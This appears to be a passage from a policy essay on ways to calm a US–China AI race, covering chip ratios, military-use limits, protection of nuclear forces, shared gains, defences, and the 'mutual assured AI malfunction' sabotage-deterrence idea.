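States could also forbid particular uses of AI, such as swarms of drones that choose their own targets, or malware placed in a rival's power grid. This would directly remove part of the advantage they are racing for, but inspectors would struggle to verify it. A drone under human control can look exactly like one that AI controls, and a software update can hand control to the AI overnight. It would be easier to count the drones, or to keep long-range ones away from places such as the Taiwan Strait.

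Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would voluntarily stop developing AI once it showed dangerous abilities such as hacking, because armed forces want those abilities. The same objection applies to limits on military uses, since a government has most reason to break a promise about a weapon when that weapon might win a war.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in November

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point he spoke of "any military decisions" that AI makes, but at another he said only that no major military operation should start without human involvement.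 The second rule would allow a general to order an offensive on Monday and then let AI choose every target until Friday, which the first would forbid.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a vaguer account. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention military decisions or report any agreement about AI. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

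Even the stricter rule would do little to reduce the advantage that rivals are racing to gain. The head of US Central Command said during the war on Iran that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, so the United States could apparently have fought the whole air campaign under that rule. The rule might do more to prevent accidents, such as two drone fleets starting to shoot at each other before anyone has decided to fight.

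The US and Chinese governments had already agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that these steps wouldn't restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between them, and notes that they include no verification or enforcement. She treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstanding each other. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 served a similar purpose and didn't remove any missiles.

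The competition continues. Three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department announced its new licensing rule for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect chip restrictions to test the improvement in relations. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

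### Leaving nuclear forces alone

A state has less to fear from falling behind if it knows its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. In the earlier payoff example, a worried government was willing to lose 10 by joining a race because staying out carried a one-in-ten chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 20. If secure nuclear forces cut the possible loss to 80, the expected loss falls to 8, and the government does better by staying out.

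Rivals could promise not to hack one another's nuclear command systems, attack early-warning satellites or follow missile submarines in agreed waters. They could also limit missile defences, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. That treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors, later cut to 100, so each knew that most of its missiles would get through. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

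Interceptors and their radars are large enough to count, but a limit on hacking is nearly impossible to verify. A state can't prove that it has no hidden access to a rival's command network. A promise to stay out of these networks might still help, because a government that found an intruder could treat it as a clear breach instead of ordinary spying. But each state would still have to protect its own systems and hide its own launchers.

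So far, the major powers have agreed on much less. In 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That might prevent an AI from starting a nuclear war, but it wouldn't stop either side from using AI to search for the other's missiles.

Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen, and the three declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) is scathing about it and points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same vow about nuclear war in 1985.

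### Sharing the gains

A leader could make coming second less bad by sharing medicines, technology or income from AI with its rivals as well as its friends. Recipients could easily check that they had received these.

Sharing output would probably raise living standards more than it would change the balance of power. Suppose the leader's economy has grown to 30 and the follower's to 12. If the leader gives away 5 per cent of its output, the follower gets 1.5 and becomes about 12 per cent richer. Even this generous gift lowers the ratio between the two economies only from 2.5 to 2.1, and the follower could spend the money on missiles.

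Whether a ceiling calms the race also depends on what the leader shares with the follower. Access to the leader's AI over the internet is useful only until the two countries quarrel and the leader cuts it off. Chips inside the follower's borders would keep working, so the leader would be less willing to sell them. The United States and China are discussing lower tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from each other, but only on non-strategic goods. Bessent said that the United States doesn't want to separate the two economies and just needs to "de-risk", which suggests that it will keep withholding the technology that matters most for AI.

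### Stronger defences

Better defences make an attack less likely to succeed, and a state can build many of them without a treaty or inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues warn, for example, that hackers could switch large numbers of digital thermostats on and off until the power surges burned out transformers, which can take years to replace. A country with a stockpile of spare transformers would have much less to fear from such an attack.

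Software can be hard to repair because some power and water systems can't stop running while engineers install an update, and others use programs whose makers have gone out of business. This is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers on infrastructure to keep their advantage. AI that can rewrite old programs may help, but owners will still have to test the new version and find a safe time to install it.

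Some defences would make a rival less safe. An effective missile shield, for example, would let its owner attack without fearing retaliation, whereas spare transformers for a power grid threaten nobody. States that want to calm a race should therefore limit their defences against nuclear missiles, but protect their power grids and hospitals as well as they can.

The five measures would cost the United States and China different things.

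| Measure | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio of chips | Much of its lead in computing power | The hope of overtaking it, and secrecy about its data centres |
| Limits on military uses | Autonomous weapons that might offset China's larger numbers | Some of the military value of its drone industry |
| Protection of nuclear forces | Some missile defence and submarine tracking | Attacks on American warning satellites |
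| Sharing the gains | Income, and some control over its technology | Some independence, if it came to rely on American AI |
| Stronger defences | Secret software flaws that it could have exploited | The same |

The chip ratio looks like a bad deal for the United States unless it gets something in return, such as limits on Chinese drones. A bargain covering several kinds of power would be more complicated than a treaty about AI alone, but Japan made such a bargain in 1922, when it accepted a smaller fleet in return for weaker American and British bases.

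### The threat of sabotage

States that can't agree on limits might threaten each other instead. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and no state tries because each expects this response.

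They describe a series of increasingly serious actions. A state begins by spying on its rival's AI developers. It can then use hackers or coerced insiders to quietly spoil a training run, so that the result is merely disappointing. If that fails, it can openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, first by cyberattack and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

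Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this situation because large AI projects are hard to protect. Data centres above ground can't survive hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They also suggest joint off-switches, and inspections by AI that would report only whether a site was following the rules.

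MAIM could enforce a ceiling. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would break a treaty not backed by the threat of force. A government tempted to build superintelligence in secret might hold back if it expected rivals to find and wreck the project.

There are good reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as well as nuclear deterrence has. A nuclear power can wait until missiles have landed before it retaliates, but a state that sabotages an AI project has to act before it knows whether the project is dangerous. Suppose that one in 20 large AI projects is a secret bid for dominance, and that a state's spies recognise 90 per cent of these but also wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of the projects they suspect will be harmless.

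Sabotage may also cause only a short delay, since developers keep copies of their models and can train them again elsewhere. The victim might strike back, especially if the damaged data centre also served its banks. The threat of sabotage has to be mutual, but a state with a large lead in hacking could wreck its rival's projects while protecting its own from cyberattack, so the rival could respond only with missiles.

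### Could sabotage stop a build-up of permitted AI?

The threat works best against a single enormous training run, which has a location and a finishing date, unlike a build-up of permitted AI. If the ratio of a leader's computing power to its rival's grows 3 per cent a month, it doubles in two years, but no single month looks like an emergency. If the leader's computing power is spread evenly over 100 data centres, the rival would have to destroy 50 of them to undo the doubling, which would start a war.

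Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare data centres that run everyday AI services, which they would identify through inspections. But a country could quickly switch such a data centre from answering customers' questions to designing missiles, using the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI, and the top of their escalation ladder includes attacks on many data centres at once. A ceiling might therefore fail to calm the race, because a rival might tolerate a build-up for years and then attack in desperation.

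An agreed ratio of chips would at least give the threat a definite trigger. If a treaty allowed two to one and a state reached two and a half to one, everyone could see that it had broken the rules. Its rival could then build more data centres of its own, which would be a milder response than sabotage. The naval treaty of 1930 had a similar clause, which let members build extra ships if an outsider's new ships threatened them.

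### Living with inequality

A ceiling might not need all these additions, because states have often lived with large inequalities of power. Canada and Mexico don't try to match the American armed forces. Russia, though far poorer than the United States, doesn't take orders from Washington. On this view, a ceiling only has to keep rivals from being able to conquer each other, even if it leaves one of them much richer and better armed.

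China's nuclear history supports this view. In the mid-1980s the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads and China probably had fewer than 300. For decades, China made little effort to catch up, apparently because it thought enough of its weapons would survive an attack to let it retaliate, and that this threat would deter one.

An inequality that grows quickly is harder to accept than one that has lasted for decades, because the weaker state can't tell where it will stop. Canada also has a friendly neighbour, whereas China and the United States each plan for a war with the other. China was patient for a long time, but since about 2020 it has been expanding its nuclear forces rapidly, and many analysts think one reason is fear of American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. The United States had far fewer warheads by then than in the 1980s, but China seems to have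 become less sure that its own would survive.
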